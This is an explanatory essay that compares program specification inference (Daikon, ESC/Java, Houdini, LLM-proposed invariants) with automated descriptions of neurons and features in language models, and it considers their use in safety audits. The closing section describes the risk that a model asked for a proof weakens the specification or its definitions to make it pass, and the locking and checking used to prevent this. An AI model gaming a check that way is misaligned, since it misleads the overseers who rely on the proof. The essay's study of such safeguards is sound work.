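# Auditing AI model components the way software engineers infer program specifications

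## How programs and network components are described from observed behaviour

A specification states precisely what a program does or should do. Most programs lack one, so software engineers have built tools that infer specifications automatically from a program's code or its runs. This is called specification inference or specification mining. Many of these tools run the program on a collection of inputs, record what happens inside it, and guess rules that fit the record.

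Interpretability researchers do something similar with neural networks. Nobody wrote the rules that a large language model follows. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model predicted text well, and whatever rules it follows are somewhere in those numbers. Researchers try to recover them. One routine method runs the model over a large body of text, notes where a small part of the model becomes active, and has a second language model write a sentence about what that part responds to. Researchers would like to use these sentences in safety audits, to check a model for hidden bad tendencies before anyone relies on it. For that, the sentences have to be true even of inputs that nobody has tried yet.

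Guessed rules about ordinary programs have the same problem, and software engineers have spent longer on it.

### How Daikon guesses rules

An invariant is a property that holds every time execution reaches a given point in a program, such as an index never being negative or a list always being sorted. A tool that only observes runs can establish only that a property held in those runs, which makes the property a *likely invariant*, a guess about all other runs. The classic tool for finding likely invariants is Daikon, which Ernst (2000) presented as a prototype in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants*.

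Daikon first adds instructions to the target program so that it prints the values of its variables at certain points. By default, these are the entry and exit of each procedure (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*). Daikon reports properties at the entry as conditions that held whenever the procedure was called, and properties at the exit as statements about what the procedure did. The user then runs the program over a test suite, the set of inputs on which Daikon observes it. Daikon leaves only the choice of these inputs to the user.

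Daikon next generates candidate properties by filling in templates. In 2007 it had 75 templates with blanks for variables, such as x is constant, x is never zero, x lies between a and b, y = ax + b, x ≤ y, x is an element of y, and x is sorted. It fills the blanks with combinations of the variables available at each point, including expressions that the code never mentions, such as the array element at a particular index. In its simplest form, the algorithm assumes every candidate is true, checks it against each recorded set of values, and discards it at the first contradiction. It then reports the remaining candidates.

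So the inference works by elimination. A candidate property is permanently removed by a single counterexample (an input on which it is false). A candidate with no counterexamples is kept if it passes a statistical filter against coincidences.

Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, and its test suite consists of the calls (5, 2), (9, 4) and (7, 1). The table shows a few candidate properties at the function's exit, checked against those three calls and then a fourth, (3, 8).

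| Candidate | (5, 2) returns 5 | (9, 4) returns 9 | (7, 1) returns 7 | (3, 8) returns 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| result = second argument | false: discard | | | |
| result = first argument | true | true | true | false: discard |
| first argument > second argument | true | true | true | false: discard |
| result is odd | true | true | true | false: discard |
| first argument is odd | true | true | true | true |
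| result ≥ first argument | true | true | true | true |
| result ≥ second argument | true | true | true | true |

After three calls, the remaining candidate properties include "result equals the first argument". This is true of those three calls, which all happened to put the larger number first, but not of the function in general. The call (3, 8) rules it out. That call is still consistent with "first argument is odd", and only a call with an even first argument would show that this property was also a coincidence of the chosen inputs.

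The two inequalities at the bottom of the table hold for every input, but they do not fully specify the function, since a function that added two positive numbers would also satisfy both. To identify the function, the tool needs a template for "the result is one of the two arguments" or one for the maximum. Without either template, it cannot find the right answer, however much test data it has. Ernst's dissertation acknowledges that the method is complete only for the kinds of invariant it checks, and that it is not sound, because a property can hold for ten thousand executions and then fail.

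After three calls, Daikon would not print "result ≥ first argument", because "result = first argument" already implies it and Daikon omits redundant statements. If a later call disproves the equality but not the inequality, Daikon prints the inequality. More tests can therefore add lines to the report, even though they can only shrink the set of candidates.

Daikon reports accidents of the test suite as likely invariants in realistic code too. Ernst and colleagues demonstrate it on a small Java class that implements a stack, a collection from which the program always takes the most recently added item first. One likely invariant was that no item on the stack was ever null, Java's marker for "no object". Nothing in the class requires this, but the test suite had never pushed a null. Ernst and colleagues still consider the invariant useful because it reveals a gap in the tests, just as "x >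 0" can show a tester that nobody tried zero or a negative number. However, it is useful only to someone who knows what the class is for and can recognise the invariant as an accident.

The simple algorithm is slow on large programs because the number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of variables. Ernst and colleagues report that their optimisations, most of which skip candidates that others already imply, cut the number to check by 99%. A team that included Ernst and several other Daikon developers used Daikon to generate partial specifications for a set of air-traffic control tools with more than a million lines of code. On programs of that size, though, the user often has to restrict it to part of the program or trim the list of candidates.

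Daikon infers rules about values, while another branch of the field infers rules about the order of calls, such as that a program must open a file before reading from it and must not read from it after closing it. This branch takes its name from *Mining specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002). Its tools turn records of programs' calls into a finite state automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the calls allowed in each. Ernst and colleagues regard such automata as complementary to their own formulas. A formula about values at one point in a program cannot naturally express the order of events.

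### How language models describe neurons

A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. The layers contain simple units called neurons, each of which computes a single number, its activation, at every token. A neuron is one example of a component, which is any part of a network that researchers describe as a whole. A component description states, usually in plain language, what makes the component active or what it causes.

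In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for describing components of language models. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in detail in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, drawn from GPT-2's training data, through the model and recorded each neuron's activation at each token. These excerpts are the probing dataset, which serves the same purpose as the test suite used with Daikon. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with each token's activation written beside it, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.

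To score the description they used what they called simulation. GPT-4, now given the description and some text it had not seen before, predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

score = covariance(a, s) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of s)

A score of 1 means the prediction rises and falls exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means the description did not help predict it. The score does not depend on scale, so a simulation that predicts exactly half the true activation everywhere still scores 1.

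Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a little over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". When Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise on random neurons, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and a weaker model simulating the neurons, the average score was about 0.12. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it captures only a correlation, not the mechanism behind it.

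The team raised scores by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own description, checking how the neuron behaved on them, and having GPT-4 revise the description. Daikon would have discarded a candidate invariant once it found a counterexample. A writer can always patch a plain-English description by adding an exception or using a broader word, so a counterexample does less damage to a description than to an invariant.

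The 2023 outline (collect activating text, write a description, predict activity on other text) is still standard, but most of the parts have changed. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave the describing model 40 examples instead of five and varied how they picked them. With only the strongest examples, the model often wrote concise, specific descriptions that missed the rest of what the component did. With examples from every tenth of the activation range, the descriptions could become too broad to mean much. They also replaced simulation with questions that take less compute. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and a whole passage and judges whether the component is active anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, certain tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are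 correct. They reasoned that telling active from inactive matters more than predicting the exact strength, because the components they studied are active in less than 0.01% of passages. Writing descriptions this way costs about $200 per million components.

The scores in use in 2026 are mostly variations on these. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four: simulation, detection, fuzzing, and *purity*, which measures whether high activations occur only for the described concept. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (August 2026) uses a light pipeline that gives a language model up to five top examples, gets a one-sentence description in a single call, and tests it on held-out active samples and random other ones. It reports the result as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of samples picked out by the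 description that were really active) and recall (the share of really active samples that the description picked out). *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead uses a matching test, in which the task is to pick the five snippets out of ten that belong to the neuron with a given description. The other five strongly activated other neurons, which seems to make the test fairer than using random text.

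The most elaborate current version uses AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before they describe it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a judge model given such descriptions could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. They also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with simulated ones, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage in the range where the neurons fire strongly. Finally, they could use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This last result is more impressive than the first, because random text differs in many ways from the subject a neuron responds to, and a judge can often tell the two apart using a rather sloppy description.

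### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so much of the work since 2023 has instead described the parts of a second, easier-to-read network trained to imitate part of the model. This second network is usually a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce the list of activations x at some place in the model using a much wider hidden layer in which almost every value is zero. In a common form, hidden unit i has the activation a_i = max(0, e_i · x + c_i), and the reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of a_i d_i over all units, where the vectors e_i and d_i and the number c_i are learned in training. Training minimises the gap between x and its reconstruction while keeping few units active at once. In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues used, fewer than 60 units were active at once, out of as many as 131,000. Each direction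 d_i is a *feature*, which researchers treat as standing for one concept.

A transcoder is built like an autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, so it imitates a step of the computation and not just a state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits, the groups of components that together produce some behaviour. Circuits are hard to trace through autoencoder features because each feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. The resulting circuit is either too large to read or fails to separate the model's behaviour on one input from its behaviour across inputs.

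Both devices add a source of doubt that is absent with Daikon, whose records come from the program itself. A description of a transcoder feature is about the transcoder. Whether it also holds for the model depends on the transcoder's faithfulness, meaning how closely the transcoder matches what the model computes.

### Counterparts

Comparisons between networks and programs are older than any of these scores. In June 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likened interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program without its source code. Olah's table of parallels matches the network's parameters to the program binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then interviewed Itay Yona, an expert in reverse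 engineering software, and published the notes as Nanda and Yona (2022), *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to Yona, experts rarely try to decompile a whole program. They run it on many inputs, form hypotheses, look for an input that would distinguish between them, and read closely only the part that matters. Work in the 1990s had already extracted finite state automata from small recurrent networks, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count it as part of the field's history. Ammons, Bodík and Larus later inferred the same kind of automata from program traces.

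Specification inference is a narrower relative of reverse engineering. It produces statements in bulk and with little human judgement, which is also what automatic description of components does. The parts line up roughly like this:

| In program analysis | In interpretability | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Program point | Component | The source code supplies the points; the analyst chooses the components |
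| Test suite | Probing dataset | Testers often write tests to exercise the program; a probing dataset is usually a sample of ordinary text |
| Template set | Description language | A template set is a finite list of exact forms; plain English is open-ended and vague |
| Mutant: a copy of the program with a small fault inserted on purpose | Intervention: a deliberate change to a component's activity, such as switching it off | A mutant alters the program's code; an intervention usually alters one value while the model runs |
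| Program prover | Network verifier | Both try to prove a property for all inputs in a stated set, but a prover can take an invariant as it stands, while somebody must first turn a description into a formula |

Most of the looseness comes from two places: the kind of statement that each method produces, and the choice of what to describe.

### Verdicts and scores

A computer can check in a few steps whether a candidate invariant, such as "result = first argument", is true at each observation. For a neuron description such as "words to do with boats", a person or a model must decide whether *anchor* counts and how active the neuron must be to count as active. Descriptions therefore get a score instead of the true-or-false verdict an invariant gets. The thresholds for these scores are lenient by a programmer's standards. A simulation score of 0.8 put a neuron among the best-explained in GPT-2,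 yet a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance in the neuron's activity unaccounted for.

A description is also a stronger claim than a typical invariant. "Result ≥ first argument" is only a partial truth, and Daikon can report many such truths about one program point. "This neuron is active on words to do with boats" is naturally read to mean that the neuron is active on those words and not on others. The description is too narrow if the neuron is also active on other words, and too broad if it is inactive on some words to do with boats. Detection scores include inactive passages to catch descriptions that are too broad.

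Because a description needs a reader, its wording can affect its score. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded descriptions without changing their meaning, scored them again, and computed the fraction of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. On two models, this fraction was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection and 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation, which is good. It was only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing, so fuzzing scores depend heavily on phrasing. Daikon does not have this problem, because "x < y" and "y > x" have the same truth value in every run.

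The advantage of plain language is that an analyst does not have to foresee the right template. A describing model can come up with "similes" or "the second half of a date range" unprompted. But OpenAI noted in 2023 that a neuron might represent a concept that people have no word for. A describing model would then report the nearest thing it can express, as Daikon does when it has no template for the maximum.

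### Choosing the units

The source code lists a program's variables and marks where each procedure begins and ends, so a Daikon user doesn't have to decide what counts as a variable. Olah pointed out in 2022 that people who work from a compiled program lose this information. They have only a long stretch of memory and must divide it into variables before they can work out what any of them means. A network's activations pose the same problem, and Olah thought that finding the right divisions was arguably the central task of the field. Yona noted that software mostly represents its inputs in standard, recognisable ways, whereas the representations in a network are hard to find.

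The analyst chooses how many units a sparse autoencoder has, so it would be odd to ask which of two autoencoders has the right number of variables. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues used one autoencoder with 16,000 features and another with 131,000. On a sample of 10 million tokens, about 10% of the smaller one's features activated fewer than 200 times, compared with an average of 30% for the larger one's. The researchers suspect that the larger autoencoder had learned more features specific to its training data.

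Researchers trained a second network to interpret the first because individual neurons seemed to be a bad unit of analysis. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons mixes unrelated concepts together and cannot be read until a second network separates them. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. The essay was partly a retraction, since Cammarata had started the 2023 OpenAI project and helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. Its evidence includes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs,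 and 2–4% remained unexplained. Much of what had looked like arbitrary mixing was growth from one idea to a related one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is imprecise, because it depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what the auditor counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or three is a judgement about words. The uncertainty about how to score descriptions therefore also makes it uncertain what there is to describe.

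Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains that a neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the product to a running total that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap interpreted this vector using the J-lens, a tool for translating a model's intermediate states into concepts. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two things that seem unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name *John*, which an automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention.

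That example is as much evidence against a method as it is evidence for neurons. Daikon describes both the entry and the exit of a procedure. Most component descriptions cover only what activates the component, which is closer to the entry, but some components are simpler to describe by their outputs. Paulo and colleagues had already found such a feature, which makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Some of the apparent mess inside networks may come from describing units by their inputs when their outputs are simpler.

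Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons give as sparse an account of a model as sparse autoencoder features do. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a November reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so even if each neuron has a clean description, there are many to read for a single token. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons,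 although the neurons involved mostly relate to that fact.

Any Daikon user would ask what was in the test suite, and another reply raises the same question about the neuron results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the results rest on, and whether the results would hold for gibberish, patterns the model has to learn on the spot, or malicious prompts. Safety auditors care most about these inputs, and a sample of ordinary text will contain few of them.

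The choice between neurons and features remains open. Anthropic's interpretability group spent years trying to break models down completely into interpretable components, but this is no longer its main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that over the previous year the group had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's unspoken reasoning and tracing the causes of particular incidents.

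## Proofs of inferred program specifications

Daikon infers likely invariants from a finite number of runs, and only a proof can establish that they hold in all the others. In *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (2002), Nimmer and Ernst gave Daikon's output for eleven Java programs to an automatic checker, which proved 96% of the invariants. This surprised them because invariants inferred from small test suites could easily have been mostly accidents of the tests.

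### What a proof has to show

A small loop from Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, shows what proving an invariant involves. The loop starts with x = 0 and y = 100. As long as y is above zero, it adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. The goal is to prove that x > y when the loop ends, and the proposed invariant is 5x + 3y = 300. The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because 5·0 + 3·100 = 300.
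2. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because 5(x + 3) + 3(y − 5) = 5x + 3y.
3. It is strong enough for the goal. The loop ends with y ≤ 0, so 5x = 300 − 3y ≥ 300, which makes x at least 60 and therefore greater than y.

The first two steps show that the invariant is true however many times the loop runs, and the third shows that it is useful. The invariant x ≥ 0 passes the first two steps but fails the third because it doesn't rule out the loop ending with x and y both zero.

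A true invariant can also fail the second step because the prover lacks another true invariant that the proof needs. In this loop y takes the values 100, 95, 90 and so on down to 0, so y ≥ 0 is always true. But the second step has to cover every state that the invariant allows, including y = 3, which the program never reaches. From y = 3, the next pass gives −2, so the step fails. If we add the invariant "y is a multiple of 5", both invariants can be proved together.

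### ESC/Java

The checker in the 2002 experiment was ESC/Java, which Flanagan, Leino and colleagues built and described in *Extended Static Checking for Java* (2002). Without running the program, it looks for common errors such as using a null reference as if it were an object or reading past the end of an array. The programmer writes annotations, which are comments in a fixed format. A precondition must be true when a routine is called, a postcondition must be true when it returns, and an object invariant must be true of an object whenever one of its routines starts or finishes. ESC/Java translates each routine and its annotations into a logical formula, which it passes to a theorem prover. If the prover cannot prove the formula, ESC/Java prints a warning.

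ESC/Java checks one routine at a time. When a routine calls another, ESC/Java uses the called routine's annotations and ignores its code. It assumes a routine's preconditions when checking the routine itself, and checks those preconditions wherever the routine is called. Without annotations, it has almost no information about the rest of the program and produces a great many false alarms.

Flanagan and colleagues demonstrate ESC/Java on a 24-line class that stores a bag of integers and can remove the smallest. The checker first gives five warnings. Three disappear once the programmer adds annotations specifying that two arrays are never null. The other two remain even after the programmer specifies that the bag's size is between zero and the length of its array, and both are caused by real bugs. The loop counts from 1, but Java arrays start at 0, and removing an item from an empty bag sets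 the size to −1.

ESC/Java can also miss errors, which its designers accepted to limit the effort of using it. It ignores arithmetic overflow. By default it examines one pass through a loop and the next test of the loop's condition, then assumes that the remaining passes cause no error. When Flanagan and colleagues had it examine two passes on a large program of their own, it took 20% longer and gave one new warning of possible interest. Five passes doubled the time and added no genuine warnings. This tradeoff is reasonable for a bug finder, but it means a "verified" invariant has passed a weaker test than the three steps above.

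### Eleven programs

Three of Nimmer and Ernst's programs came from a data structures textbook, one came from Java's standard library, and seven were solutions to assignments in an MIT programming course. For each program, Nimmer and Ernst ran Daikon over a test suite, inserted its output into the source code as annotations, and ran ESC/Java. They edited the annotations as little as possible until ESC/Java accepted all of them and confirmed that the program could not crash with a runtime error.

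This gave them three counts: reported invariants that ESC/Java verified, reported invariants that it did not verify, and missing invariants, which ESC/Java needed but Daikon had not reported. They left out redundant invariants because nearly all of those were provable and would have inflated the score.

| Program | Lines of code | Verified | Unverified | Missing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
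| FixedSizeSet | 28 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DisjSets | 29 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StackAr | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QueueAr | 56 | 42 | 0 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Graph | 99 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| GeoSegment | 116 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RatNum | 139 | 25 | 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| StreetNumberSet | 201 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Vector | 202 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
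| RatPoly | 498 | 70 | 10 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| MapQuick | 1,031 | 145 | 3 | 35 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Total | 2,449 | 530 | 24 | 55 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The totals give the two headline figures:

precision = verified / (verified + unverified) = 530 / (530 + 24) = 530 / 554 ≈ 0.96

recall = verified / (verified + missing) = 530 / (530 + 55) = 530 / 585 ≈ 0.91

Precision here means the share of reported statements that ESC/Java could prove, rather than the usual share that are correct. Most of the 24 unverified invariants were in fact true. Recall depends on the task. The 55 missing invariants are those that ESC/Java needed to rule out runtime errors, and a more demanding task would have required more invariants.

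### The stack

StackAr is a stack that keeps its items in an array. Its variable topOfStack holds the position of the newest item, or −1 if the stack is empty. Without annotations, ESC/Java warned of many possible runtime errors. Daikon reported 25 invariants. With these and two annotations that the system always adds for such arrays, the warnings disappeared and ESC/Java verified all 25 invariants.

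Six of the annotations describe the stack between operations. The array exists, and it can hold any kind of object. The position topOfStack is between −1 and the array's length minus one, inclusive. Every slot up to topOfStack contains something, and every slot above it is null. For the constructor, Daikon found that the requested capacity must not be negative, that the array's length equals this capacity, and that topOfStack starts at −1. For the routine that removes the newest item, it found that topOfStack drops by one if the stack was not empty and that the items below the top stay the same. It also found that the routine returns the top item, and that the result is null exactly when the stack was empty. The textbook's comments describe what the class does but don't mention the first six properties.

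One of these verified invariants, that every slot up to topOfStack contains something, implies that nobody ever pushes a null onto the stack. Ernst and colleagues later used this kind of rule as an example of an accident of the test suite. Pushing a null would break the invariant, so ESC/Java can prove it only if the push routine has a precondition that its argument is not null. ESC/Java assumes this precondition holds when it checks the routine. Tests that never push a null therefore produce both the accidental rule and the assumption that makes it provable. Nimmer and Ernst acknowledge that no checker can assess whether a specification matches what the programmer intended.

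### Why some true invariants failed

RatPoly, a class for polynomials with fractional coefficients, had ten unverified invariants, all of them true. For example, the class never stores a coefficient of zero, so Daikon correctly reported that one routine never returns zero. As in the y ≥ 0 example, ESC/Java could not prove this without another invariant, in this case that the stored coefficients are never zero. But that invariant could not be written in ESC/Java's annotation language, which had no way to refer to the contents of the Java collection that stored the coefficients.

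The queue had the opposite problem, because the checker needed a rule that Daikon could not express. QueueAr stores its items in an array that wraps around, so the items in use may continue from the end of the array to the beginning. The rule that unused slots are null has to distinguish an empty queue, a queue in one piece and a queue that wraps, and Daikon had no template that complicated. Without this rule, the checker could not prove many of the class's other postconditions, and recall fell to 0.76.

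### What the failures revealed about tests and code

Other unverified invariants were false, and each reflected a gap in the tests. RatPoly's tests for division covered a wide range of positive coefficients, but every negative coefficient had −1 as its numerator. Daikon reported this pattern as an invariant, ESC/Java could not prove it, and the programmer could see from it which values to add. Other tests never tried certain operations on a full or an empty stack, or never filled a queue far enough to wrap around. Nimmer and Ernst describe fixing these gaps as effortless.

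Nimmer and Ernst also found two errors in the code, though not strictly through failed proofs. In version 1.1.8 of Java's development kit, the toString routine of Vector, which turns a list into text, crashed if the list contained a null. Their tests had executed every part of the code without triggering the crash, but Daikon's report that the elements were always non-null on entry to toString led them to the error. In StackAr, they expected Daikon to report the invariant that unused slots are null. When it did not, they discovered that the makeEmpty routine left old items in the array. They corrected this before counting. A reader needs to know what the class should do to notice that an invariant is missing.

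System tests, which run a whole application that contains a class, tended to produce good invariants immediately. Unit tests, which exercise one class in isolation, did worse, even though programmers write them to cover boundary cases. Nimmer and Ernst give two reasons. Unit tests concentrate on the boundaries, so their use of a class is statistically unlike normal use, which makes Daikon's filter against coincidences less reliable. They also make few calls, often only three or four per routine, so the filter has too little data. Three of the eleven programs came with system tests. Two of these needed at most one additional line of test code and the third, RatNum, needed 39, but three programs are too few for a proper comparison.

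The headline figures therefore describe Daikon after somebody had repaired the tests. Nimmer and Ernst wrote the suites for two programs themselves and extended most of the others, usually in under half an hour and with Daikon's own output as a guide. A companion study, by Nimmer and Ernst, in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, shows how much this matters. With a tiny suite that made 32 calls to the stack, precision was 0.54 and recall 0.52. A suite with 141 calls raised them to 0.83 and 0.73, and one with 2,783 calls to 1.00 and 0.95. For the queue, even the best suite reached only 0.74 and 0.75. (The companion study counts annotations in its own way, so these figures are not directly comparable with the table.)

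The programs were also small. The largest, MapQuick, computes driving directions, and Nimmer and Ernst left out seven of its 25 classes, three of them because the program used them so often that the recordings would not fit on disk. The task was modest too, since ESC/Java had to prove only that MapQuick does not crash, not that it finds the shortest route. Nimmer and Ernst suggest that the information needed to prove this may be unusually easy to pick up from runs. The 96% is good evidence that a few thousand well-chosen calls can reveal most of the simple rules that keep a small class from crashing, but I would not read it as a general rate at which observed patterns turn out to be true.

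### Houdini's opposite route

Daikon infers specifications from program runs and leaves the proving to another tool. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes a tool that needs no runs. Houdini guesses a very large number of annotations from the program's text and uses ESC/Java to eliminate the bad ones. For every integer field, for example, it guesses all six comparisons (<, ≤, =, ≠, ≥, >) with other fields and with constants such as −1, 0 and 1. Many guesses contradict each other, but this does no harm because ESC/Java will refute at least one of any contradictory pair.

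Houdini inserts all the guessed annotations, runs ESC/Java, deletes every guess that ESC/Java refutes, and runs it again. It has to repeat the check because ESC/Java assumes the other annotations while checking each one, so a guess that passed earlier may fail once another is deleted. The loop stops when a round deletes nothing.

The result is the largest set of guesses that ESC/Java accepts when it assumes only the guesses in that set. Let V be any set that meets this condition. In the first round, ESC/Java checks the members of V while assuming all of V and many other guesses. Extra assumptions never make it refute a guess it would otherwise accept, so all of V survives. The same holds in every later round, so the final set contains every such V.

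Houdini ran for 62 hours on a proprietary program of 36,000 lines. It generated 25,703 candidate annotations and kept 31% of them, including many trivial ones such as "this array's length is at least −1". These annotations cut ESC/Java's warnings from 3,615 to 774. Flanagan and Leino report that inspecting a hundred of the remaining warnings took nine hours and revealed three real errors. On a 500-line program, 11 warnings remained. Seven concerned type conversions, which Houdini does not handle, and the other four were real errors.

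Houdini's weakness is that it deletes true annotations when ESC/Java cannot prove them. If it guessed y ≥ 0 for the loop above but could not guess "y is a multiple of 5", it would delete y ≥ 0 and then everything that relied on y ≥ 0. Daikon's output would still contain a true invariant that the checker cannot prove. Houdini also does not guess statements of the form "A or B", which keeps the number of rounds manageable but loses some necessary annotations. Nimmer and Ernst suggested combining the tools by giving Daikon's output to Houdini, and Flanagan and Leino had already built a prototype that ran the program first to discard guesses that the runs contradicted.

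Guesses about code that can't be checked pose a different danger, because they can go unrefuted and still be worthless. Suppose Houdini guessed that a library routine's result is both below zero and at least zero. Without the library's code, ESC/Java could not refute either guess. It would conclude that the routine never returns and skip all the code after the call. Houdini therefore makes only mutually consistent guesses about libraries.

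### Language models as the source of guesses

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to guess invariants. A model can propose invariants that no template contains, and how it arrived at them does not matter because a verifier accepts or rejects each one.

In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a verifier to check at once whether a proposed invariant is true and whether the target property follows if it is assumed. On 866 C programs, GPT-5.2, the best of nine models, produced 710 invariants that the verifier confirmed. But these helped solve only 21 more programs than the verifier could solve alone within a minute, and only one more within 500 seconds. Unhelpful invariants explain part of the gap. In a sample of 50 attempts that ran out of time, 19 invariants merely repeated the property to be proved and 9 were trivial, while only 7 were false.

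Pinto and colleagues found a similar gap on 123 harder cases. GPT-5.2 proposed a correct invariant in 72.4% of them, but the invariant sped up the proof in only 37.1%. Verifiers do not always produce illuminating invariants either. For the loop with x and y, one verifier produced a list of 21 alternatives, which a language model condensed to 5x + 3y = 300. The proof then took half as long. Pinto and colleagues trained small models on invariants condensed this way and then rechecked, which raised a 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct proposals from 22.8% to 44.4%.

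The problem of true statements that can't be proved without a missing companion statement has also recurred. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion*, give the example of a loop that counts down from x. The invariant that the counter never drops below zero is true if x starts at zero or above, but an earlier tool, AutoSpec, checks the loop before that precondition has been written, so it discards the invariant. Chen and colleagues instead have a language model discard the proposals it judges wrong, and call the verifier only once all the annotations for a function are ready. Their system verified 37 of 51 simple programs, compared with 27 for AutoSpec and 36 for another tool, SpecGen. On 11 programs with more complicated loops, which they built themselves, it verified 10, while AutoSpec verified none and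 SpecGen two. Without the judging step, their system also verified none of the 11. The model can still discard a true proposal by mistake, but the verifier checks everything the model keeps.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (February 2026) compared five ways of annotating C programs and found that rule-based generators produced provable annotations more reliably than language models, which produced a wider range of annotations. By November, language models could do far more. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 complex algorithms in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One was Hopcroft and Tarjan's test of whether a network stays connected after the loss of any two nodes. Many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days.

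Their method adds a check like Daikon's to the proof process. Before trying to prove an invariant, the model runs the algorithm on random inputs and discards any proposed invariant that turns out false. A second test takes a state from a real run, alters it so that the proposed invariants still hold, and checks whether the next step breaks them. This test would find the problematic y = 3. A third test drops parts of the invariant to see which ones the proof needs. Running the program first takes little compute and shows whether the model should abandon a statement or look for another invariant needed to prove it.

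### Proving the wrong specification

A model that has to produce a proof could also succeed by making the specification easier to prove. Wesselink and colleagues therefore have a person approve the specification before the proof work starts, and then lock it. They also lock every definition that the specification uses, since someone could weaken a definition without changing the specification's text. Other checks reject unproved assumptions. *DafnyPro* (2026) likewise compares each annotated program with the original to check that the model has not altered it, and removes loop invariants that an iteration does not preserve.

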